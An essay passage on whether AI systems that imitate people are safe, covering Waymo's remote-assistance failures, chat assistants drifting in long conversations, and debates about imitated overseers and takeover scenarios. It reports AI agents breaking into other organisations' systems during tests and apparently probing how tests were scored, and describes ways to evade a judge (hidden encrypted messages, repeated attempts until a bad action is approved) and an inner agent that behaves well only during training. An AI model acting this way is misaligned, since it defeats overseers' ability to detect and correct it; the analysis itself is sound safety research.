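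A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. This fixes the known failure, but the cars will also cross more dark intersections without a human check.

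### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), state officials counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing a bus since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, but more incidents followed in January.

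*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) presents preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Its software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

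Here the software detected that it was uncertain, stopped and asked the right question, but the person answered wrongly. In Cohen and colleagues' theory, such an error could not count against the imitator, because the imitator is by definition supposed to do whatever the demonstrator chooses. Waymo had told Senator Markey that its software can reject unsafe suggestions, but a proposed path is easier for the software to check than the answer to a factual question it could not resolve itself.

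In the report, the senator asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the error. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. A policy trained on how people drove on that road that morning would have learned to pass it too. In this case, a hand-written rule would have been a better guide than the demonstrators.

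### Robots that learn from corrections

Robots outside the laboratory rarely have service records on this scale, but some companies have published long trial runs. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a model it first trained on demonstrations. The robot then practised by itself, with people taking control remotely to correct serious mistakes, and a second network learned to estimate how close each situation was to success. Further training taught the model to prefer actions that improved this estimate.

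The company reported that this training roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. It ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home, and used it to assemble boxes in a factory. These runs are much longer than a typical laboratory trial, but the company chose the tasks and reported the results itself. The method combines human corrections with a form of reward training, so the results do not show how much the corrections alone contributed.

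### Long conversations with chat assistants

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chat assistant in its search engine, Bing. Within days, users published long conversations in which the assistant had become hostile or declared its love for them. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the assistant repetitive or provoke answers outside the intended tone, partly because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. One would expect this from a model trained to continue human text.

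Microsoft limited each session to five exchanges and each user to 50 a day, and began to relax the limits within a week. The session cap prevented long conversations without changing how the model behaved in them, and it also cut off conversations that were going well.

Providers still report the problem, although longer conversations are now normal. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a model that correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that its safety training should have prevented. This agrees with the laboratory finding that assistants drift from their usual character in emotional conversations. Neither company published how often the problem happened, and both assistants had further training after learning to predict text,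 so the reports do not show how much of the problem comes from imitation.

### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The companies also train such agents with rewards for completing tasks, so these incidents do not test pure imitation. The largest case was an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR concluded that the agents in that case seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Reward training could plausibly encourage that, although people also try to find out how they will be graded.

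The incidents also do not show that imitation alone would have been safe. A purely predictive model could be given the same test and tools for comparison, but it might fail to attack anyone simply because it was less capable. For proposals that use an imitator to restrain an agent, the incidents show that the agents need restraining, but not whether an imitator could do it.

### Situations that have not yet occurred

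Service records are most informative about failures that have already happened. They can show whether an update made a known failure rarer. For example, the school bus incidents after Waymo's recall showed that its update had not been enough. Service records can also show that human help gets some stopped cars moving again, but estimating the full value of that help would require knowing what the cars would have done without it.

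As in the robot trials, a long record without a particular failure gives only an upper limit on how often that failure happens. After 200 million miles without a certain kind of accident, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week could still have up to about three a year, at 95% confidence. This limit assumes that the roads, software and fleet size stay the same.

The power cut violated that assumption. By December 2025, Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and its cars had handled smaller power cuts well by asking for confirmation at dark signals. But none of that driving had taken place with much of the city dark and a larger fleet needing confirmation at the same time.

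## Arguments for and against letting an imitated person act or judge

Nobody has yet put an imitated person in charge of a powerful AI system, so the case for doing so rests mainly on argument. The simplest proposal is Paul Christiano's "copycat", from the same Arbital essay as the block-stacking robot. A copycat predicts what its user would do in the copycat's situation and does that.

A person is never in a machine's situation, so Christiano imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, choosing from the same outputs available to the machine. If the user knows things that the machine's sensors miss, the copycat predicts what the user would do given only the sensor readings. It can use ordinary planning software for this, since knowing which plans would work helps predict which one a person will follow.

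The claimed advantage is that the copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". It would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in the same position. Taylor and colleagues make a similar claim for a system that does what a trusted person would have done after some thought. If it worked correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if that person had the system's abilities. But they warn that a badly worded objective could reward the system for operating on the person's brain to find out what they would have done.

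### What an inexact copy guarantees

Christiano himself thought the copycat was seriously flawed. A machine that surpasses people in many ways may still be unable to match them exactly, and the block-stacking robot shows that the closest available imitation can be a bad one. He concluded that designers have no guarantee that an imitator will do only what the user would do. He also concluded that they should not want such a guarantee, because the robot's best option is to stack slowly, which the user never does.

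Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Taylor's co-authors, argued in 2018 that it matters a great deal how an inexact imitation differs from the original. Suppose someone asks an imitated programmer for a program that solves a Rubik's cube. It is easy to test whether the program works, but hard to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would not add anything like that, and an imitation that was slightly less clever but otherwise the same probably wouldn't either. But if all we know is that a human examiner cannot tell the imitation from the programmer, its program could contain anything the examiner would miss.

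Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his plans did not depend on it. He hoped instead to have a more capable overseer examine the imitator's internal workings. Researchers have also found that some simulations of people answered factual questions better than the people themselves and overreacted to experimental treatments, so their errors are not simply those of a slightly less clever person.

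In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano looked for a way to combine direct imitation with training a system to earn the user's approval. Approval training suits a weak system that is unlikely to fool the user, while imitation suits a system powerful enough to imitate successfully, and real systems are often strong in some respects and weak in others. One option is for the person to adapt the demonstrations to what the machine can copy. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* notes that researchers already do this informally when they choose tasks and methods that their systems can manage. But the person and the machine can then use only the methods available to both, which may achieve much less than either could alone.

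### Many fast copies

Michael Cohen (2019), in *Just Imitate Humans?*, asked whether large numbers of imitated people, running much faster than human thought, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. Cohen is also the first author of the later papers on the conservative Bayesian imitator. To collect the data, he would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and sounds, and record what they typed. The imitator would learn the group's policy, and the designers would freeze it once they were satisfied with it. Copies of the imitator could then write code, monitor computers or manage other copies. If there were several households, labelling each recording by household would let the operators choose which one to imitate.

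In the discussion that followed, Cohen described a version that keeps learning and asks the real people when it is unsure. It holds a weighted list of models of the people and acts on the models' weighted average. Before each action, it calculates how much it expects to learn from the people's choice. If that amount exceeds a threshold ε, it asks them to choose.

This expected information gain equals the sum, over all models, of each model's weight times its KL divergence from the average. No term in the sum is negative, so whenever the imitator acts alone, the true model's term is at most ε and its divergence from the average is at most ε/w, where w is the true model's weight. With ε = 0.0001 nats and w = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 nats. With the same ε and a weight of one in a million, the limit is 100 nats, which guarantees almost nothing. As with the conservative imitator, the protection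 depends on the list including the true model with a reasonable weight.

The faster imitations run, the harder it is for real people to keep up with them. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed do 100,000 person-days of work every day. If they passed 1% of that work to real people, it would take 1,000 people to do it.

### Whether copying a mind is harder than doing its work

Taylor and colleagues feared that an engineer's mind might be harder to learn than engineering, and Yudkowsky argued more generally that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose play scholars cannot distinguish from a particular master's than to build one that beats him. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper.

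Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, developed this objection in his exchange with Cohen. An imitator has to spend effort on irrelevant details, such as an image that reminds someone of the past, while a reward-trained agent can ignore whatever does not affect its reward. The imitator's knowledge can also be second-hand. To trick someone into revealing a password, an imitator has to model a demonstrator's idea of the victim, while a reward-trained agent can model the victim directly.

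Cohen accepted that reward training needs much less data for tasks that do not involve people, such as chess. But he argued that an agent trying to take over the world would also have to predict people under many possible plans, while an imitator only needs to predict its demonstrators in the situations that actually arise. He also expected an imperfect imitator to get quirks wrong more often than anything important to the task, because the task determines most of what people do. Dai was not convinced, because a dangerous agent might need to know only that people would oppose it, while a safe imitator would have to represent their values accurately.

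Later developments partly support each side. Language models learned to imitate human writing usefully without a detailed model of each writer, so rough imitation required fewer resources than this argument might suggest. But companies usually add reward training to improve the models' abilities, and Waymo now relies much less on recordings of human drivers than it once did. Christiano had predicted something like this in Arbital's *How common is imitation?*, where he wrote that the difficulty with scaling up such methods was that they might stop working and be replaced or augmented, rather than become dangerous.

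### Imitating people who have AI help

If people cannot do a task well enough to demonstrate it, they can use an AI system to help. In Christiano's example, one system carries out basic movements, a person combines these movements to perform a complex task, and a second system learns from recordings of this. The person can then use the second system to demonstrate something harder.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post, writes this procedure as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])). H is the person and A[n] is the system after n rounds. Each round has two steps:

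1. In amplification, the person answers questions with the help of many copies of the current system.
2. In distillation, the designers train a new system to imitate the answers of the person and the copies together, but faster.

Hubinger (2020) calls this imitative amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. With unlimited data, computation and model size, it would approach an enormous tree of people who answer questions by consulting one another. The hope is that such a tree would be safe because people make all the decisions in it, and the designers can choose and instruct those people. The person and the current system also inspect each new system for deceptive or dangerous behaviour.

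Hubinger points out that the inspectors are at least as capable as the system the new one is learning to imitate, but that the new system could still surpass them, for example by finding a more efficient way to produce the same answers. Even a system weaker than the inspectors might be able to hide its deception, since hiding something can be easier than finding it.

The method also assumes that people can break hard problems into parts they can solve. Hubinger notes that this assumption fails if a task needs insight that no tree of people can reproduce. Yudkowsky's example was an organisation of workers who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He could not see how they would invent an advanced method for training neural networks without blindly following a procedure that none of them understood. In that case, the workers' good intentions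 would not make the procedure safe.

Christiano replied that systems become dangerous through particular kinds of optimisation, which designers could try to avoid in each round. He said he was not claiming that good parts always make a good whole. He also thought that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers, and proposed settling the question with experiments on simple tasks.

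### How errors accumulate

Small errors can grow quickly when imitators depend on one another. Suppose each person or copy introduces a mistake on 1% of questions and divides each question into five smaller ones for helpers, who do the same. A wrong answer at any level makes the final answer wrong. Asking three helpers each question and taking the majority answer prevents most of this growth, but only if their mistakes are independent.

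| Levels of helpers | Wrong answers with one helper per question, or three who always err together | Wrong answers with three independent helpers per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 79% | 1.2% |

Repeated rounds of training add a further problem, because each system learns to imitate any errors that nobody noticed in the round before. Hubinger suggests saving human effort by letting the model answer some of the questions in the person's place, perhaps those on which it is confident. The person would then no longer answer the questions that the model is confident about but gets wrong.

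### Why copies make the same mistakes

The same issue arises when several imitated judges vote on a decision. Suppose five judges are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9%. If they are always wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and four of the judges add nothing. In the middle row of the next table, half of each judge's errors come from questions that fool everyone, and the rest are independent.

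| Share of questions that fool every judge | Wrong majority, 5 judges | Wrong majority, 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 0.00002% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding judges removes only independent errors. Copies of one imitator make few independent errors because they have the same weights. Given the same input, they compute the same probabilities for the possible answers, and their answers can differ only because words are chosen at random. If an imitator would answer a question wrongly 90% of the time, the majority of five copies will be wrong more than 99% of the time. Voting among copies therefore removes occasional mistakes but reinforces consistent ones, as a low temperature did in the chess experiments.

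Mistakes are likely to be consistent where training data is missing or misleading, as on Pomerleau's dirt road. Imitating five people would help with errors that only one of them makes, but not with errors that come from the model used to imitate them all.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes the same point about AI systems that carry out safety research, warning that shared weights, data and training may make their outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. Human judges are not fully independent either, since they often share an education or a prejudice. But designers can choose people with different backgrounds, whereas copies of one imitator all have the same gaps in their training.

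### Judging in the person's place

Predicting which of another system's actions a person would approve of seems easier than acting in the person's place, because people can often recognise good work they could not produce. Taylor and colleagues call the overseen system approval-directed and point out that even a judge cleverer than the system may be unable to assess its actions. For example, a system asked to write a novel might copy an existing one and change the wording, which is easier to do than to detect. A system that draws cats could hide an encrypted message in the least significant bits of the picture, and a judge without the key could not distinguish the message from random noise.

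Christiano suggests that the system submit a report with each action. A system that writes a novel, for example, could list the books it borrowed from. The designers would have to reward informative reports even when a report lowers the action's score. Taylor and colleagues did not know what form a report should take if it had to reveal offences nobody had thought of.

Replacing the human judge with an imitation makes oversight much cheaper, but it also gives the overseen system many more chances to find the judge's mistakes. If an imitated judge wrongly approves one bad action in 10,000, at random, a system that tries 10,000 bad actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, and a system that tries 50,000 has a 99% chance. Few people would have time to judge that many actions. Yudkowsky expected a much cleverer system to manipulate ordinary people directly if it earned its reward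 from their approval, and Christiano agreed that amplification fails if it produces that kind of optimisation.

Random checks can keep the imitated judge's training examples up to date. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai described a scheme, which Christiano had also proposed, that sends a random sample of cases to real people. They answer without seeing the imitated judge's answers, and the judge learns from theirs. Because the sample is random, the new examples come from the same mixture of cases as the judge's decisions in use, including any cases that the overseen system has started to produce. However, if the overseen system exploits the judge in only one case in a million, a 1% sample would include such a case only about once in 100 million decisions.

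A faithful imitation of a judge also repeats the judge's errors. When the Waymo agent failed to recognise a school bus, the mistake affected one car, but an imitation that had learned to give the same answer could repeat it across the whole fleet.

### People in strange situations

Dai's other objection is that even a perfect copy of a person would not always be safe, because people are not always safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Someone who behaves well with little power over others might behave differently as one of thousands of fast copies that could control a great deal.

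The copies would also have reason to suspect that they are copies, especially if their job was to manage other copies. Dai asked whether they might panic, or want to reshape the world according to their own ideals. If someone asked an imitator about a childhood that the recordings do not cover, it would have to invent one, and might later notice that the story did not make sense.

Cohen considered these problems minor compared with the usual risks of advanced AI. He did not expect well-adjusted people to kill everyone, however strange their circumstances became. To judge the risk, he asked whether the real people would do anything dangerous when the imitator called them in to choose an action, since an accurate imitator would do only what they would do.

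This reply is reasonable for unusual tasks, but less reasonable when a copy discovers that it is a copy. The people being imitated know that they are real and can go home, so their choices are little evidence of what they would do if they learned otherwise. Asking them to imagine it would produce hypothetical answers, which have predicted behaviour poorly in studies of simulated people. Designers could reduce the problem by giving imitators only short, ordinary tasks, but the proposal would then lose much of its power.

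### Learning over months

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A person who spends a month on a new subject can then do things they couldn't do before. Most current language models keep nothing from one conversation to the next unless a separate program stores it.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that an imitator with fixed weights cannot reproduce this kind of growth. As a person learns, the connections in their brain change, and the imitator would have to represent all those changes in its temporary internal activity. In his example, a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that is already in its training data. It cannot imitate the learning that takes him from one to the other,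 at least not well enough to extend it to years of work in a new field.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could imitate Joe's learning, because it could consider every possible learning algorithm, including Joe's. A real neural network can represent far fewer algorithms. This is again a failure of realisability, but more recordings of Joe would not fix it.

One reply is that a model can write notes to itself. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment about a model whose training data contains nothing on linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. To understand each sentence of a textbook, the model would need concepts it had never learned. It would produce every word with the same weights and a limited number of processing steps, and its own notes would be as hard to understand as the textbook. A student would also find the first chapter difficult,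 but would understand the second more easily because the first had changed her brain.

Other participants disagreed. Written reasoning lets a model carry the result of one step into the next, so the number of steps is not fixed. Reward training might teach it to write explanations that it can learn from quickly, and much useful research may not need concepts as new as linear algebra once was. As far as Byrnes knew, nobody had run the experiment. His indirect evidence was how language models had handled unfamiliar work up to early 2026, and it may not apply to later models.

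Participants in a 2025 forum exchange discussed a similar test in chess. AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, would train to grandmaster strength, a rating of about 2500. An imitator would learn from records of that improvement. The designers would then freeze the imitator and ask it to keep improving to 3500, far beyond any human player. One side was sure this would fail, while the other thought a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero.

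Designers could instead let the imitator's weights keep changing, but its safety then depends on what drives the changes. If an agent learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, then continues to learn by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. An imitator could avoid this by continuing to learn only from people, but they would have to keep up with it. In 2019, Dai pointed out to Cohen that people could not read everything that a fast imitator had read, so their answers would train it to behave like someone who had forgotten most of it. Cohen then took learning new skills from a textbook off his list of tasks, but he thought that people could still provide good enough examples for the other tasks by reviewing only the last hundred or so actions and observations.

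## Arguments over whether a good imitator could cause a catastrophe

Cohen's 2019 proposal assumed that an accurate imitator would be about as safe as the people it imitates. He later defended this assumption with Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the work on the conservative Bayesian imitator, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). They argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

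Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to justify every step leading to it, because training pushes an imitator towards a safe target. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, which trains agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They recommend that regulators restrict agents that plan over the long term, without placing the same burden on imitators.

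Much depends on what counts as good imitation. Suppose an imitator behaves exactly like a person except in one run out of 100,000, when it does something catastrophic. KL(person‖imitator) is then only 0.00001 nats per run, and testers would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The catastrophe would make the imitator easy to tell from a person, but only after it had happened. The argument therefore requires the imitator to be accurate in rare and unfamiliar situations, where the guarantees for behavioural cloning are weakest. The conservative imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed would help, but it is not yet practical.

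Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper answering six arguments for the opposite conclusion. The arguments come from three blog posts, a short story, a social media message and a research paper, and Cohen and Hutter rewrote each as a series of steps. In most of the arguments, some part of the imitator takes control of the imitator's behaviour to pursue its own goals.

### Goals inside a predictor

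Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) responds to the suggestion that an "oracle", a hypothetical AI system that only answers questions, would need no goals and would therefore be harmless. Yudkowsky argues that it would need goals to decide how to think, because it would have to choose problem-solving strategies, gather information and find a good answer among an immense number of possible ones.

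Applied to imitation, the argument is that predicting a person accurately sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to, and that some part of the system makes these decisions to improve the prediction. Control over humanity and all its resources would help with almost any goal, including this one, so the part making the decisions would try to gain it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that making one accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. They also consider how the attention-steering part would model the effects of its choices. A narrow model would cover only the calculation that leads to the prediction, while a broader one would place that calculation on a computer on Earth, where it could affect other things. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible outside effect until it produces an output. The narrow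 model is much simpler, since the broader one must also specify how each possible choice would change the state of one particular machine. They accept that the system must know a great deal about Earth to predict people, but doubt that it would model its own internal choices as acting on Earth.

Yudkowsky stressed that every calculation has physical effects, since electrons move and a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull. Cohen and Hutter accept that such effects might be exploitable in principle, but they think a part of a system with no reason to look for them is unlikely to discover the first one.

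This reply is convincing for behavioural cloning on fixed recordings. The model's predictions don't change the next training example, so training never favours a part of the model that accounts for effects beyond the current prediction. The reply is less convincing if the imitator's outputs influence its later training data, as in DAgger, or if designers reward the outcome of long tasks, because a part that accounts for its wider effects could then have an advantage.

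Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2023 message, writing that a system that can simulate a person doing means-end reasoning, which is choosing actions for their expected effect on a goal, has that ability somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter do not dispute this, but they deny that the ability is dangerous by itself. Suppose the imitator works out which emails and bank transfers a person would use to have computers manufactured. The calculation leaves a list of keystrokes in memory, and no computers get made unless something carries the keystrokes out. The calculation itself would be dangerous only if the planner treated writing to the machine's memory as its available actions, which imitating a person does not require. Human planning is also rather lazy compared with planning that uses every available resource, and only the human kind helps to predict people.

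An imitator with access to email and a bank account would carry out the plan, but the plan would be the sort a person makes. Yudkowsky's point matters more if the imitator is later trained on reward, because a system that can already plan may need little of that training to start planning for other goals.

### Predictions planted from another universe

Christiano's argument, from a 2016 essay, is about Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument in more detail.

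1. A short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve there.
2. The beings work out that their universe is simple, so a Solomonoff predictor in some other universe would give it noticeable weight.
3. They look for civilisations that use such a predictor for important decisions. They then arrange for some easily specified part of their own universe to reproduce the data that this predictor receives.
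4. The program that simulates them now predicts correctly and gains weight. At a crucial moment the beings insert a mistake that serves their interests, such as a prediction that leads the predictor's users to build an AI with the beings' goals.

The post uses the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, to estimate how short such a program could be. The rules, a starting pattern and a way to read out data might take 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. By comparison, the observations that identify an important decision made with a Solomonoff predictor might contain a million bytes.

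Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings are unnecessary. To imitate data from Earth, the beings must pick Earth out of all the important worlds they could try to influence, and then pick the right place on Earth to take data from. A program could make the same choices without simulating any beings, and would be shorter. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings were simpler, people should believe that such beings had produced everything people have ever observed.

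If the program with the beings is 30 bits longer than the direct one, it has about a billionth of the direct one's weight. No recording can change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until the planned mistake. If the program with the beings is 30 bits shorter, the predictor follows the beings almost completely. The dispute is therefore about which program is shorter, and nobody has calculated this.

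In 2021, Cohen also argued that the beings could not know which part of their universe the program reads out, so they could not aim their message. Christiano replied that they could send it through many parts at once, and that the simplest places to read from are far easier to specify than a particular camera on Earth. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers it possible, rather than likely, that his argument is correct for the advanced systems people will build.

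Christiano's argument relies on a predictor that ignores how long a program takes to run. A neural network uses far too little computation per prediction to simulate a civilisation. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the beings could understand the predictor well enough to control it, since they would have to do so with much less computation than the predictor uses. One participant in that discussion replied that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. The argument gives little reason for concern about the networks in use today, and is more relevant to theoretical guarantees for imitators that consider every program.

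### An imitator that plays the villain

Cohen and Hutter draw another disaster scenario from Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* (2022). As they reconstruct it, an imitator of human text starts to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It predicts that the AI in the story will take over the world, and acts accordingly. They note that Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

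They reply that the best explanation of text written by people is that people wrote it, so an imitator would not normally make this mistake. Someone could start such a story deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, a program that used a language model to pursue the goal of destroying humanity. Even then, the imitator would continue the story as a human author would. Human authors can describe a takeover in general terms, but they do not know how to carry one out, so the imitator's story would not lead to a real takeover even if its output were connected to the internet.

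The first part of the story is more plausible than Cohen and Hutter's reply suggests, since chat models do sometimes drift from their usual character. Their reply then depends on the limits of what human authors know. Those limits are reasonable protection against extinction but weaker protection against lesser harms such as breaking into computers, which requires only skills that some people have and have written about. An imitator can also combine the strengths of many people, as some of the chess models did.

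### Planning further ahead than people do

Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that because human decisions involve planning, a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something close to human planning when it imitates them. But the model will not learn exactly the right process, and it might become a planner with dangerous aims. In Krueger's example, the person plans over a limited period, or has goals that can be fully satisfied, and the imitator learns the same process without that limit.

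For example, someone who keeps a shop stocked plans a few weeks ahead and stops when the shelves are full. A planner with the same aim but no limits would have a reason to control the suppliers, and eventually anything else that could ever leave a shelf empty.

The version without limits may be simpler to describe. Suppose its description is 20 bits shorter, so a Bayesian imitator initially gives it about a million times the weight of the human version. This advantage halves with each recorded choice to which the version without limits assigns half as much probability as the human version does. After 20 such choices the two have equal weight, and after 40 the human version is about a million times more likely.

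Cohen and Hutter expect the recordings to contain plenty of such choices. People sometimes work very hard, for instance on the wording of a paper or on making ever smaller computer chips, but nobody has ever taken over the world just to make sure of a result. An imitator could in principle learn that people plan like humans in most situations and perfectly in a few, but Cohen and Hutter see no reason for training to prefer such a cumbersome explanation of the whole data set. It would also be hard to build a data set of perfectly planned actions by mistake, because people generally cannot recognise them.

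They also consider whether a messy learning process might arrive at unlimited planning because it is only a small change away from human planning. They reply that training scores an explanation by how well it fits the data, so an advanced learner that was so close to a better explanation would probably find it.

In an online discussion, Krueger called a similar reply a very good argument but was unsure whether it was decisive. He was thinking of a neural network rather than a Bayesian predictor, and such a network might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. His original post also gives reasons to doubt the danger, including that errors in imitating a person may be fairly harmless and that designers could choose models that cannot easily learn to plan. Krueger was very uncertain how much the problem matters.

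Cohen and Hutter's reply works only if the recordings include choices on which the two planners would differ. A shop worker who cannot influence the suppliers will fill the shelves under either description, so even a thousand recordings of that worker may not show which is right. A very broad collection of human writing records many people passing up chances to gain money or influence, which is evidence against an unlimited planner. Recordings of one narrow job may contain no such evidence, and the difference between the planners would appear only if the imitator later received more power than the worker had.

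An imitator also gives some weight to a planner that behaves like a person until a new kind of event occurs, and Cohen's theorem about reward-trained agents depends on this. An imitator acting alone would seldom switch to the planner's behaviour, but an agent trained for reward and limited only by a KL budget could do so every time. Cohen can therefore consider imitators fairly safe and still warn against using them to restrain other agents.

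An early phase of unlimited planning would do little harm if the imitator did not act until training had finished, because further training would correct it. The phase would be more serious if the planner could prevent that correction.

### An inner agent that behaves well only during training

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described such a possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Cohen and Hutter apply it to imitation by comparing two networks that make the same predictions during training. One simulates how a person might behave and outputs the result. The other contains an agent with a goal of its own. The agent's model of the world includes the facts that it is a program on a computer on Earth, that training will change its parameters if its outputs differ from the person's, and that its outputs will affect the world once training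 ends. So it imitates the person during training to protect its goal, and pursues the goal afterwards.

These networks have the same training loss, so the outcome depends on which kind training is more likely to produce. Hubinger and his co-authors claim only that training might produce the deceptive kind.

Cohen and Hutter first object that the paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, and that studying one algorithm gives only weak evidence about another. However, Hubinger has since applied the idea to imitation. In an online discussion, he wrote that a model that only seems to behave like a trusted person is probably unsafe even to train, since it may have a different objective that produces similar behaviour. He also thought some fairly simple agents could imitate safely if their goals concerned only their own outputs and not the state of the world.

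Cohen and Hutter's next objection is about the agent's beliefs. Any agent that emerges in an imitator does so because it improves predictions, and it can do this without representing anything that happens after the current prediction or identifying itself with a particular program. Existing planning algorithms calculate the effects of possible actions without representing what they themselves are. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the deceptive network is more complicated than it first appears.

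Language models have access to the relevant facts, since their training text includes explanations of how developers train and release neural networks. But using these facts to predict text is different from using them to choose outputs. As with the attention-steering part, training on fixed recordings does not favour an agent that plans beyond the current prediction, though reward training on long tasks might.

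The last objection is that the agent could not protect itself from being removed by training. Part of the deceptive network has to calculate what the person would do, and during training the agent's only job is to approve that part's answer. Cohen and Hutter argue that this takes no intelligence, so training should replace the agent with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use. They expect this even if the agent and the imitating part share parameters. Similarly, a network that has learned to name the subjects of images and the artists of audio recordings will gradually lose the ability to recognise artists if it is then trained only on images.

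A small example shows what this objection depends on. Suppose the network mixes a faithful imitation, with weight g, and the agent's preferred output, with weight 1 − g. The agent controls g through a signal a, by the common formula g = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). At some step the faithful imitation gives the recorded action a probability of 0.7, and the agent's preferred output gives it 0.1. The slope of the log loss with respect to a, which determines how strongly training changes the signal, is

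−0.6 × g(1 − g)/(0.1 + 0.6g).

| Weight on the faithful imitation (g) | Slope of the log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.375 |
| 0.99 | −0.0086 |
| 0.999999 | −0.00000086 |

Training pushes the agent to approve more fully, but the gradient shrinks almost to zero once the agent nearly always approves. Cohen and Hutter doubt that even a superintelligent agent could bring the gradient close to zero, but in this example consistent approval is enough, at least for the agent's own signal.

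However, training also does nothing to maintain whatever would make the agent behave differently later. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, a parameter that nothing else sustains falls to 37% of its size after 100,000 steps and to 0.7% after 500,000. Whether the agent persists could therefore depend on the length of training, the strength of the decay and how many of its parameters have other uses. Cohen and Hutter themselves say this objection is not decisive, because it depends on the design of the network.

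They have a better case against such an agent arising. If the agent does not improve predictions, and a network without it is simpler, pure imitation training is unlikely to produce it. Their case is weaker when the imitator starts from a network previously trained with rewards, because that network may already contain the agent.

### Human motives and unlimited power

Other critics question the opening argument. When Vasco Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Matthew agreed that imitation is probably safe but thought the reasoning was weak. He argued that no human has gained total control over humanity because none has been able to. There are no data on what people would do with that ability, so the historical record cannot show that an imitator would refrain from using it.

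A defender of the paper replied that few people would want such power. Someone who received $10 million would probably invest it safely instead of taking great risks to reach $10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, and there would probably be many imitators, which would make it hard for any one to dominate the rest. Even a person who gained total control would be unlikely to want extinction, if only because nobody would be left to admire them.

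Matthew answered that this confuses what people want with what they can do. He expected at least 10% of people to take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent if they could keep and spend it. He agreed that most people would not choose extinction, but pointed out that this is an extrapolation without direct evidence.

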